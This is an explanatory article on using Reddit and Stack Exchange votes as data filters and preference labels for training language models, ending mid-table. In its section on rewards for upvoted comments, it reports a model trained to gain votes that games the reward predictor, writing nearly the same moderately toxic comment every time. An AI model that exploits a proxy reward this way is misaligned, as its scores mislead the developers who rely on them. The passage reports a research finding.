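# Upvotes and engagement counts as data filters and preference labels for language models

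## How votes enter the training of language models

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of existing writing which piece is likely to come next. Its developers have to decide which writing to include and, later, which of the model's possible answers count as good. Both decisions require more human judgement than a developer can easily pay for. Users of websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange already vote on each other's writing, and developers have used those votes as a cheap substitute.

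How well votes substitute for judgments of quality depends on what they measure. A highly voted answer to a programming question has probably worked for somebody. Votes on answers to moral questions are harder to interpret. Readers may vote for the answer that reasons well or the one that most forcefully expresses what they already feel, and a model that learns from their votes may come to favour the same kind of answer.

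### Votes, scores and ranking

Reddit is a collection of forums ("subreddits") where users submit posts and comment beneath them. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Readers on both can click an up or down arrow beside a text. The site displays the upvotes minus the downvotes as the text's score, or "karma" in Reddit's slang. A comment with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8, and so does one with 108 upvotes and 100 downvotes, although the second has split its readers almost evenly. The score is an engagement count, which is any tally of audience reactions to a text, such as likes, shares, replies or votes.

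A score of 10 may not mean the same thing on Stack Overflow as on Reddit. According to Stack Overflow's *Why vote*, an upvote signals that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful". Pew Research Center describes Reddit votes simply as a way for users to indicate their opinion of something they have read. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) pointed out that downvoting on Stack Overflow took away some of the voter's reputation (the points that unlock privileges there), while downvoting on Reddit carried no penalty, and guessed that downvotes were therefore rarer on Stack Overflow.

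Scores also affect what the next visitor reads. Stack Overflow said in *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) that voting was meant to move good content to the top of the page and wrong content to the bottom. The site lists answers from the highest score to the lowest. The answer accepted by the asker used to come first regardless of its score, until Stack Exchange announced that Stack Overflow would rank it by votes like the rest. According to the introductory guide *What Is Reddit?*, Reddit also takes age into account, ranking the newer of two posts with equal scores higher. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that Reddit shows the top 200 comments under a post. Its example post had 29,266 comments, so more than 99% of them would fall outside the first view.

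Reddit has tried to make the order of comments fairer to newcomers. In 2009 it introduced a sort that asks what share of upvotes a comment would have if many more people voted, and takes a cautious estimate. With p as the share of upvotes so far, n as the number of votes and z as a constant for the desired confidence (1.645 for 95%), the estimate is

[p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)] / (1 + z²/n)

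A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote gets about 0.68. One with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes gets about 0.56 and ranks lower, although its plain score (upvotes minus downvotes) is 20 and the first comment's is 9. A comment with a single upvote gets only 0.27, because one vote is little evidence. *What Is Reddit?* gives the plain score as the default order for comments, so a researcher who uses old votes cannot assume which order the voters saw.

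Under either order, answers that already have votes tend to get more attention. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, the programmer Skeet (2009) wrote from experience on Stack Overflow that, of two answers, the one with a couple of votes gets more readers and so collects more votes. He also noticed an opposite effect, in which people gave "sympathy" upvotes to answers whose negative score seemed too harsh.

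Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, studied r/popular, a ranked feed of posts from nearly all of Reddit's forums. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months and analysed a sample of 10,000. Comments arrived faster on posts near the top, and the rate dropped steeply below rank 80. Posts with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Unexpectedly, posts with twice the total score had 48% lower odds, and the team suspected their model was missing some influence. Because the data are observational, they cannot separate the effect of a high rank from the appeal of the posts that reach it.

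How voters reach posts also changes. In April 2026, Reddit removed r/all, its other site-wide feed, and redirected r/all links to each user's personal feed, according to Clubic's *La refonte de Reddit va en décevoir beaucoup* (2026).

### Pretraining, post-training and reward models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from books and a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filtering matters because the model learns to continue whatever text it is given, with no labels marking documents as good or bad. A quality filter, the rule or model that decides which documents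 to include, affects the result only through that selection.

Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. People read a prompt (a question or task) and two answers, then choose the answer they prefer. The two answers, with the chosen one labelled as better, form a preference pair. The developer then copies the language model, replaces the copy's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the copy on many pairs until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher number. This copy is the reward model, which Askell and colleagues call a preference model.

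The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward r(A) and answer B the reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probability. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and about 0.88 when it leads by 2. Training lowers a penalty, or loss, equal to log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers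 it, and the reward model changes most on the pairs it gets badly wrong.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Its reward is how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the starting model. In both methods, the labels on the pairs determine which answers the model is trained to favor.

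Paid comparisons are expensive, and votes are a cheaper source of preference data. Askell and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and the final training of the preference model, in which the model learned from large public collections drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. Votes are not interchangeable with paid comparisons, though. A paid labeller sees two answers side by side and must choose between them, whereas a Reddit voter sees the answers in ranked order, can vote for both or neither, and may have stopped reading after the first.

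### One thread and three uses of its votes

In an invented example of the difference the method makes, someone asks on a Reddit forum whether to report a colleague who pads expense claims, and three people answer.

| Answer | Posted | Score | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 240 | Condemns: padding expenses is theft, and anyone who keeps quiet is an accomplice |
| B | 13:00 | 60 | Weighs both sides: asks how much money is involved and whether the colleague knows the rules, sets fairness to honest staff against the harm of a dismissal, and leans, with some doubt, towards a private word first |
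| C | 9:00 | 150 | Jokes about charging the leaving party to the company |

The simplest way to use the scores is to keep every document at or above a threshold and drop the rest. A threshold of 3 keeps all three of these answers. Pretraining then gives A, with its score of 240, no more weight than B, with 60, and the model learns to continue text in any of the three styles. A threshold of 100 would keep the condemnation and the joke but drop the careful answer. Developers have a reason not to set the threshold that high, because training only on the very best examples limits the amount of data, as Askell and colleagues remark about learning by imitation in general.

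The score used to select a text may also belong to a post that links to it, rather than to the text itself. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, OpenAI built WebText, the training text of its model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of 3 or more. Under that rule, the scores of A, B and C would be irrelevant. An article on workplace fraud would be included if the post linking to it had reached 3, a score far below the median of roughly 13,700 that Chan and colleagues recorded on r/popular.

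A quality classifier extends the influence of votes to documents that nobody has voted on. The developer trains a model to distinguish examples of good and bad text, then applies it to the rest of the web. Suppose text with a score of at least 100 counts as good and anything lower counts as bad. A and C are then good examples, and B is a bad one. After training on many threads like this one, the classifier could come to treat an emphatic tone as a mark of quality and reject careful essays from sites that have no voting. It could equally rely on brevity, spelling or subject, because the labels don't identify which feature earned the votes. If the threshold were 3 instead, all three answers would be good examples, and the classifier would learn how they differ from text with almost no upvotes, a difference that may have little to do with moral tone.

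Preference pairs train a model on the differences between scores. The thread yields three pairs: A over B, A over C, and C over B. The careful answer, B, is rejected in both of its pairs. A reward model fitted to these labels might give A a reward of 2, C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, which would imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the joke, C, to the careful answer. Neither a threshold of 3 nor plain pretraining on the thread would produce such an ordering. If voters favor condemnation, preference pairs are therefore the most direct way for a model to learn to favor it too.

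Converting votes to labels discards some information. A lead of 240 to 60 gives the same label as a lead of 61 to 60, unless the developer requires a minimum margin. The labels also leave out when each comment was posted. A had been on the page for three hours and C for four before B appeared, so B may have lost to both partly because it was posted later. Timing can't explain A's win over C in the same way, since C was posted an hour before A. Anyone who builds pairs from Reddit comments, as was done for the public dataset Stanford Human Preferences, has to decide how to handle these differences in posting time.

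### Moral display, grandstanding and careful judgement

Answer A is an example of moral display, which is moral language in a form that invites an audience's approval, such as emphatic condemnation, whatever the writer's motive. Moral grandstanding depends on motive, because it is moral talk meant to win recognition for the speaker's own moral qualities. The writer of A may be grandstanding, or may have lost a job over someone else's false claims and be entirely sincere, and the text would be identical. A data filter takes in text and sometimes a score, and neither shows why the text was written. Evidence about filters and reward models can therefore show at most a preference for display.

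In careful judgement, a writer weighs the considerations on each side of a moral question, asks for missing facts and states any uncertainty. B is the example. This term also describes the text, and B's author may want admiration as much as A's does. Display doesn't rule out good judgement, since a writer can weigh a case carefully and then condemn in the strongest terms, which some conduct deserves.

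The meaning of A's 180-point lead over B depends on which of three views of votes is right. On the quality view, votes are a noisy but usable sign that readers found a text informative or well made, so the lead is some evidence that A is the better answer. On the applause view, voters reward moral display when the question is a moral one, and the lead measures how much the condemnation pleased them. On the community view, votes reflect the norms of a particular forum, and the same three answers might rank differently on another one.

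## The case for votes as a filter on web text

Developers who filter web text by votes assume that upvoted text is, on average, better for a model to learn from than text taken at random. Nobody can sort the whole web by hand, but voters have already sorted part of it. A filter based on their votes only has to remove enough junk that the model learns more from what remains, even if it doesn't find the best writing.

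Benchmark results give good support to one recent filter that relies partly on votes, but only weak support to classifiers modelled on older collections of text selected by votes. Neither result shows how much the votes contributed.

### WebText and its successors

The best-known early example is OpenAI's WebText, from 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains why they built it rather than simply using Common Crawl, which held far more text than any existing dataset but much of it unintelligible. Another team had dealt with this by keeping only the documents most similar to their target test. Radford and colleagues wanted a model that could handle tasks nobody had chosen in advance, so they needed a sign of quality that didn't depend on any one task. Paying people to read a whole web archive would have been "exceptionally expensive".

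"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, used Reddit scores to filter web text. It kept links from posts with a score of at least 3, which yielded 45 million links. After it excluded anything posted after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest, slightly more than 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. It also removed Wikipedia, because so many other datasets draw on it that including it could have made test results harder to interpret.

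Radford and colleagues called the score a rough indicator of whether other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A joke page could therefore enter WebText as easily as a guide to vaccines, and some of the votes may have come from people who never opened the link. A threshold as low as 3 mostly separates pages that a few people endorsed from pages that almost nobody did. That may be enough to exclude a good deal of spam and machine-made text, which was the problem with Common Crawl.

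GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on them. This doesn't show that filtering by votes helped. The largest version of GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as its predecessor, and Radford and colleagues compared it with other teams' systems, which differed from it in much more than their data. Testing the filter would require training two otherwise identical models, one on WebText and the other on unfiltered pages.

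OpenAI published neither the text nor the code that collected it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt the collection as OpenWebTextCorpus, with 8,013,769 documents and again about 40 gigabytes of text. OpenWebText2 extended the approach to later years and all languages. Its documentation argues that manual curation is always possible but expensive, while Reddit offers "decentralized curation by design". The project planned a ready-made version with the same minimum score of 3, and a raw version with every collected page and the details of the Reddit post that linked to it. Researchers could use the raw version to change the minimum score and train a model on each result.

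WebText's forty gigabytes was small by later standards, and votes exist only for pages that somebody has posted. For GPT-3, OpenAI therefore trained a quality classifier and applied it to Common Crawl. The classifier's examples of good text included Wikipedia and books as well as WebText, so votes supplied only part of the standard. According to *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), such classifiers are the most common way to filter for quality. The discussion of the community view covers whose writing such a standard favours.

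### Dolma and the scores of comments

Unlike OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI used scores to filter the text that readers had voted on when it built an open collection of three trillion tokens for training language models. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that they started with 378 million Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to 2023 and removed every comment with a score below 3.

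They give two reasons for the threshold. Lower scores are more common among comments deep in a thread, and among content more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. Neither reason is that low-scored comments are badly written. A careful reply deep in a thread may score 1 because hardly anyone scrolled down to it, and the threshold would still remove it. The second reason implies that the threshold should leave the collection calmer, which is roughly the opposite of what the applause view would predict. Whether it does depends on how people vote on heated comments.

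The threshold was also only one of several rules. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, which would remove both a one-line joke like answer C in the expenses thread and a two-sentence condemnation, whatever their scores. They also excluded text that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or contained sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The remaining text came to 89 billion tokens, about 3% of Dolma.

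The team chose between some of their options by training small models on different versions of the data. For Reddit, they describe testing the layout of threads, where models did better when each comment was a separate document than when it was joined to the rest of its thread. They describe no such test of the vote threshold, for which they cite WebText and its open copy as precedents. The layout they chose has a drawback for moral questions in particular, because a model that reads "I would speak to him first" without the question above it can't learn what the advice was for.

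Soldaini and colleagues also object to the term "quality filter". In their view, it suggests a judgement about how informative or complete a text is, while the filters developers use select text by "inherently ideological" criteria. For the web pages in Dolma, they avoided quality classifiers and used simple rules instead, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation.

### The classifier in DataComp-LM

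The strongest evidence for a filter that involves votes comes from DataComp-LM, a project built to test claims about training data by experiment. The project collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training procedure for each model size. Teams could change only the choice of text, so a better model had to result from better data.

Li and colleagues, who ran the project, also built a filter of their own. It uses fastText, a fast and simple program for sorting text into categories. In outline, fastText gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers, averages those lists over the document to get a single list v, and computes

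P(good text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·v + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because averaging throws away the order of everything beyond neighbouring words, the program has no way to follow an argument from one sentence to the next. It can only register which words and pairs a document contains and how often.

The team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad. The bad half was a random sample of web pages that had already passed basic anti-spam rules. In the good half, 100,000 examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and the rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

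Votes decided which ELI5 text went into the classifier's training data. Each example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer, or the longest of those answers if there was a tie. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least three comments. The team then ran the classifier on all the web pages in the pool and kept the 10% with the highest probabilities.

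Applied to the thread about padded expenses, this rule would take the condemnation, A, as a good example and ignore the careful answer, B, and the joke, C. B would not become a bad example, because those come from the open web. The classifier has to separate questions with answers from ordinary web pages, not winning answers from losing ones, and B differs from an ordinary web page in many of the same ways that A does. ELI5 is also a forum for explanations, so its examples probably include few disputes about what somebody ought to do.

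Li and colleagues compared filters using CORE, an average score on 22 tests of reading, knowledge, logic and common sense, none of which requires a moral judgement. CORE adjusts each test score for guessing with the formula (a − g) / (1 − g), where a is the share of questions the model answers correctly and g is the share expected from guessing. A model with 60% on a four-choice test therefore gets (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. The published averages are multiplied by 100.

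Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.2 when trained on the pool with the fastText filter and 27.5 without it. Filtering by asking a language model whether each document was useful gave 28.6. PageRank, which ranks websites by the links that point to them, was one of the weakest methods. Keeping the top fifth of sites gave 26.1, worse than using no extra filter. Links are a kind of public endorsement, somewhat like votes, so this result is a warning that choosing text by its popularity with people doesn't automatically select good training text.

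In the more informative experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the examples of good text. They trained four classifiers, kept the 10% of pages that each one scored highest, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each selection. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same project, which used the same training settings but no classifier. The right-hand column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, where guessing gets 25%.

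| Examples of good text for the classifier | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and top-scored ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's mix) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The mix with ELI5 does best, 3.5 points ahead of the imitation of GPT-3's. The classifier modelled on OpenWebText2, whose text was selected entirely by Reddit scores, comes last, 3.6 points below using no classifier. Li and colleagues don't draw this last comparison. They say they couldn't adequately explore how much results vary from run to run, so the 0.8-point difference between GPT-3's mix and no classifier may be due to chance, though the 3.6-point gap is harder to explain that way.

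OpenWebText2 may have done badly for reasons unrelated to votes. Both its pages and the bad examples are web pages, so the classifier can use little except subject matter and the conventions of particular sites to tell them apart. The result also applies only to using a classifier to find text that resembles OpenWebText2, not to training a language model directly on OpenWebText2, which is how OpenAI used the original WebText.

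Even so, the comparison does not show that the votes caused the ELI5 mix's success. None of the four classifiers used ELI5 without OpenHermes, or OpenHermes without ELI5, so the gain could come from either dataset. Testing the datasets separately would still not isolate the effect of the votes. That would require training one classifier on the top-scored answers and another on randomly chosen answers to the same questions, and the comparison includes no such pair. If the two performed alike, the benefit would come from ELI5's format and style rather than the scores. That result seems quite likely, because the classifier only has to tell such answers from ordinary pages.

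The gain also depends on what share of pages the filter keeps. Keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% lowered CORE from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7, barely above the result with no classifier. The filter helped more with better training settings, raising CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5, which is no better than guessing, to 38.3.

Li and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly text that had passed the filter, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, one of the better small models of the time, scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation. The filter worked very well by the field's usual standard, which is how much a model learns for a given amount of computation.

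### Text that people call good and text that helps a model

Even if the quality view is right about readers, the text they think is good may not help a model most. Li and colleagues collected evidence on this when they asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and all three agreed on 281.

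The team then checked how well various filters matched these labels. They measured the chance that a filter ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 50% for random guessing. The filter that prompted a language model about each document matched the human labels best, at about 82%, but the model trained on its selections was one of the weaker ones, with a CORE of about 28.5. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, but the fastText filters with the highest and lowest CORE matched the labels about equally well, at around 73%. Li and colleagues suggest that human curators may choose text that is too uniform.

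The labellers were judging usefulness for training, which Reddit voters don't consider, and 499 documents is a small sample. But if experts trying to pick useful text couldn't predict which filter would work, ordinary readers' preferences are unlikely to be a direct guide either. Votes don't have to judge quality accurately for a filter based on them to raise benchmark scores, and accuracy might not be enough to raise them. The success of DataComp-LM's filter is therefore weaker support for the quality view than it first appears.

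### From votes to model ratings

The DataComp-LM classifier is still in use. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) calls it a strong and widely used scorer for Common Crawl. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC, a large web collection from Nvidia, and OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute, among newer projects that built on their benchmark or selection methods.

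Other developers use a language model's ratings instead of human signals such as votes. The main example is FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. Nemotron-CC partly belongs to this group too, because two educational classifiers of the same type come from it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the language models whose developers filtered text with some kind of classifier.

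The move to model ratings wasn't a response to poor benchmark results for vote-based filtering. Li and colleagues trained models of equal size on 0.28 trillion tokens from each collection. The model trained on their own collection, DataComp-LM, scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3%. However, they were comparing their own collection with a rival's, and the two also differ in ways besides the classifier, including how the builders extracted text from web pages and removed duplicates. The comparison therefore favours DataComp-LM's data as a whole, but doesn't show that a filter based half on votes works better than one based on a model's ratings of educational value.

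All of this concerns developers who publish their methods. Soldaini and colleagues reported in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. They also reported that Meta released Llama 2 but described its training data only vaguely. Closed laboratories don't disclose their filters, so outsiders can't tell whether votes help select the training text for the leading commercial models.

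### Good text near 0%, noise near 100%

A filter can raise average benchmark scores and still misjudge individual documents. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, rebuilt DataComp-LM's classifier with the same kinds of good and bad examples and examined the documents it ranked highest and lowest. They found that many documents given a 0% probability of being good were well written, especially those that resembled news. One listed fashion and cosmetics companies that had donated money and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also found that many documents given a 100% probability were plainly noise, including the top-ranked one.

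They offer an explanation for each error. News is common in the random web pages that served as bad examples and nearly absent from ELI5 and OpenHermes, so the classifier may have learned to treat a news style as a sign of bad text. OpenHermes also contains a lot of code and mathematics, so a program as simple as fastText might learn to associate unusual symbols with good text and give a high score to a page of meaningless symbols.

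The discarded news is not very alarming, because a filter that keeps a tenth of the web has to discard a lot of good writing, and the benchmarks suggest that what remains is more useful on average. The noise is a clearer fault, since it takes up room that readable text could have filled. Seo and colleagues don't say how common either error is, and they were promoting a competing method, which discards documents with an abnormal mix of common and rare words. In their benchmark tests, that method scored 9.2, a fastText filter scored 7.1, and no further filtering scored 5.8. But that fastText filter was trained on books and Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about the version that used ELI5.

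Ma and colleagues found that the ELI5 classifier kept too little web text related to programming, and that models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on text the team had chosen for variety. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that the classifier overrates symbols. The two findings could both be true if the classifier passes pages that merely look symbolic but rejects ordinary prose about programming, though neither team tested this. Like the other team, Ma and colleagues were recommending their own method.

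Model ratings don't solve the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 web documents and told a language model to rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, changing only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two associated with Nemotron-CC. The rewritten versions had higher average scores on all three. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the others rose by slightly more. Between 5% and 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, moved from a rating of 2 or below to the usual pass mark of 3. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

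Some of that increase may be deserved, because a clearly organised page can teach more than a muddled one with the same facts. But the researchers also gave human raters 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most, with the same instructions that the language model had received, and the humans' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that the small classifier had learned from labels that were already inflated, at least for documents of this sort.

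When either type of classifier scores moral writing, it responds largely to style. DataComp-LM's classifier learned good style from explanations and helpful answers, so of the three replies about the padded expenses, it would probably score B higher than A, even though voters preferred A. It might score a reply with B's measured tone and no reasoning just as high. These are guesses, because none of these studies compared the scores of condemnations and careful arguments. Testing them would take little work, since Li and colleagues released their models and code, and the test would need only a few hundred pairs of answers that reach the same verdict in different styles.

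## The case for votes as preference labels

A filter can work if votes only separate readable text from junk. Preference labels must be more accurate, because the higher-scored of two answers has to be the better one at least more often than not. Developers have accepted the risk of error because votes are plentiful. According to Askell and colleagues, developers usually collect thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons for a specific purpose. Public votes supply millions of comparisons, and nobody has to pay for the labels.

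Voters may also know more than paid labellers. A labeller takes questions on whatever subject comes up, while someone who votes on a programming answer has often had the same problem and tried the solution. People also wrote the answers, often from experience. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, argue that a single labeller can't judge whether a reply is engaging, and that doing so takes something closer to a large collective vote. That argument suits their purpose, a chatbot that people enjoy talking to, but it suits moral advice less well, because an engaging answer there may be a poor one.

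### Anthropic's preference model pretraining

The stage that Askell and colleagues inserted before the final training on paid comparisons is called preference model pretraining. For Stack Exchange, they turned each answer's votes into a whole number:

label = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative total got −1 instead, so "upvotes" here evidently means the net score. Because of the logarithm, each step up the scale takes about twice as many votes as the one before. A score of 1 gives a label of 1, a score of 3 gives 2, a score of 7 gives 3, and a label of 10 requires a score of at least 724. Acceptance by the asker therefore raises the label about as much as doubling the votes does.

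For each question, the team drew two answers with different labels and treated the one with the higher label as better. Rounding removes many near-ties, such as 61 to 60, because every score from 45 to 89 gets the label 6. Answers scoring 90 and 89 can still form a pair because their labels differ.

The Reddit rule was simpler. The team paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment and labeled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as preferred, regardless of which comment had been up longer. They used only forums they believed had the best data. Their list includes r/relationship_advice, r/philosophy and r/changemyview, where users try to argue a poster out of an opinion, so the data contained some moral discussion. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users rule on who was at fault in a dispute, because it overlapped with one of their tests.

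Stack Exchange yielded 5.8 million training pairs, about 70% of the total, and Reddit yielded 1.1 million, about 13%. The other 1.4 million pairs came from reverted vandalism on Wikipedia and involved no votes.

Askell and colleagues then trained the models on seven other tasks to find out what the stage added. One was ranking summaries that paid workers had compared, and another was choosing the most sensible continuation of an event. The other five came from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Four require a verdict, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, and the fifth requires choosing which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

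With 500 training pairs for the new task, models above about a billion parameters did clearly better on average if they had been through the stage, while smaller models gained nothing. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned more efficiently in most of the individual tests. Askell and colleagues show these gains only in graphs, so the exact benefit for the moral tasks is hard to determine.

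At least some of the benefit came from the comparisons. Models given only ordinary next-word training on the better text in each pair did about as well as models that skipped the stage. Training on the comparisons alone helped when there was little data for the new task, but as that data grew, it left the models worse off than skipping the stage. Only combining the two helped consistently. These results don't show that the benefit came from the voters' judgement, because pretraining on the Wikipedia pairs also improved later results.

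The ETHICS results provide little evidence about moral display because the tests score only a model's verdicts, not its reasoning. A model could improve on them whether it had come to prefer condemnation or careful argument.

The team also got better results when they attached the word "good" or "bad" to each text instead of training the model to rank the winner above the loser. The model learned to score the winner higher with "good" attached and the loser higher with "bad". On average, this raised later accuracy by 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and by 2 points with 5,000.

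Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on one ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks texts differently. They tested this with meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. Models that had first learned a slightly scrambled version of the order learned the true one quickly. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, they learned it more slowly than models with no earlier training. If voters ranked moral answers in roughly the reverse of the order a developer wanted, pretraining on their ranking could therefore make the developer's harder to learn.

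### Correcting for the time of posting

Gao and colleagues at Microsoft had already tried to make vote comparisons fairer. They trained the DialogRPT models on 133 million pairs, mostly from Reddit discussions in 2011 and 2012. Only 40.7 million of these compare votes. The rest compare how many replies a comment received, how long the discussion after it was, or a real reply with a random or machine-written one.

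They did not use raw votes because a dull comment in a busy forum may collect more votes than an interesting one in a quiet forum, early comments attract more votes than late ones, and a small share of threads receives most of the feedback. Instead, they compared only replies to the same comment or post, written no more than an hour apart, and required the winner to lead by a minimum margin. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be used as the loser in a pair.

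On test pairs from 2013, the model trained on votes picked the higher-scored reply 68.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a simple method that averaged each word's usual success. The same model picked the reply with more direct responses 65.9% of the time, so the comments that rank highest differ somewhat between engagement counts.

Careful judgement includes stating uncertainty, but "maybe" and "though" were among the words most associated with lower scores in the Reddit word averages. So were "lol", "wow" and "awesome", which suggests that the list partly reflects brief, throwaway remarks. The averages also cover Reddit as a whole, with no separate figures for moral discussions. Even so, a reward model trained on such votes could learn to give hedged statements lower scores in any context.

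Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset from 2023, includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later. A later comment has usually had less time to collect votes, so its lead is better evidence that readers preferred it.

The dataset has 385,563 pairs from 18 forums. Its creators chose large forums where people ask questions, value helpful replies and expect some objectivity, such as those for cooking, physics and legal advice. r/changemyview (41,646 pairs, about 11% of the total) and r/askphilosophy (11,592 pairs, 3%) often deal with moral questions. Each post needed a score of at least 10, and each comment needed more upvotes than downvotes.

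Stanford reports that a reward model built from FLAN-T5-xl, an open language model, should agree with 72–73% of the labels on unseen pairs, and with 65–80% on individual forums. Random guessing would get 50%. For stronger labels, the creators suggest keeping only pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. On the cooking forum, training on at most five such pairs per post improved accuracy even on many test pairs with narrower leads. The creators also warn that a model trained on one forum will do badly on an unrelated one.

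The creators acknowledge that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that voters see the existing score, which may influence them. No timing rule can remove either limit. Experiments have tested whether voters imitate one another.

### Rewards for upvoted comments

Votes can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that uses a fixed collection of text to estimate how much reward to expect after each possible next word, then shifts a language model towards the words with higher estimates.

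One experiment used 4 million Reddit comments and gave a reward of 10 to comments with a positive vote total and 0 to those with a negative one. The reward depended only on the sign of the total because a total that is ordinary on a large forum would be exceptional on a small one. The paper notes that there were other ways to adjust for this difference.

A separate model, trained to predict whether a comment would end up with a positive vote total, scored the results. The average score out of 10 was 4.9 after ordinary training on the comments, 7.1 after training on upvoted comments alone, and 9.8 with the new method. But the new method's output had an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of only 0.18, which means that the model wrote almost the same comment every time. Entropy was about 128 after ordinary training and 101 after training on upvoted comments.

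That comment was probably unpleasant. On a toxicity scale from 0 (harmless) to −10 (toxic), the output of the model trained on votes always scored exactly −5, or moderately toxic.

It is also unclear whether real readers would have upvoted it. Snell and colleagues found that human raters couldn't reliably judge which comments would get votes, partly because they saw neither the conversation nor the wider forum. The score of 9.8 therefore shows that the method scored well with the predictor, but it is little evidence of how readers would vote. The experiment used a small version of GPT-2, and a larger model might not fail in the same way. The result still suggests that using votes as a reward is riskier than using them to select text, which preserved most of the variety.

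### The expenses thread under each rule

Whether a careful answer counts as good, bad or neither can depend on the rule chosen. In the invented thread about padded expenses, the condemnation (A) has a score of 240, the careful answer (B) has 60 and the joke (C) has 150.

| Rule | Result for the thread | Effect on the careful answer, B |
|---|---|---|
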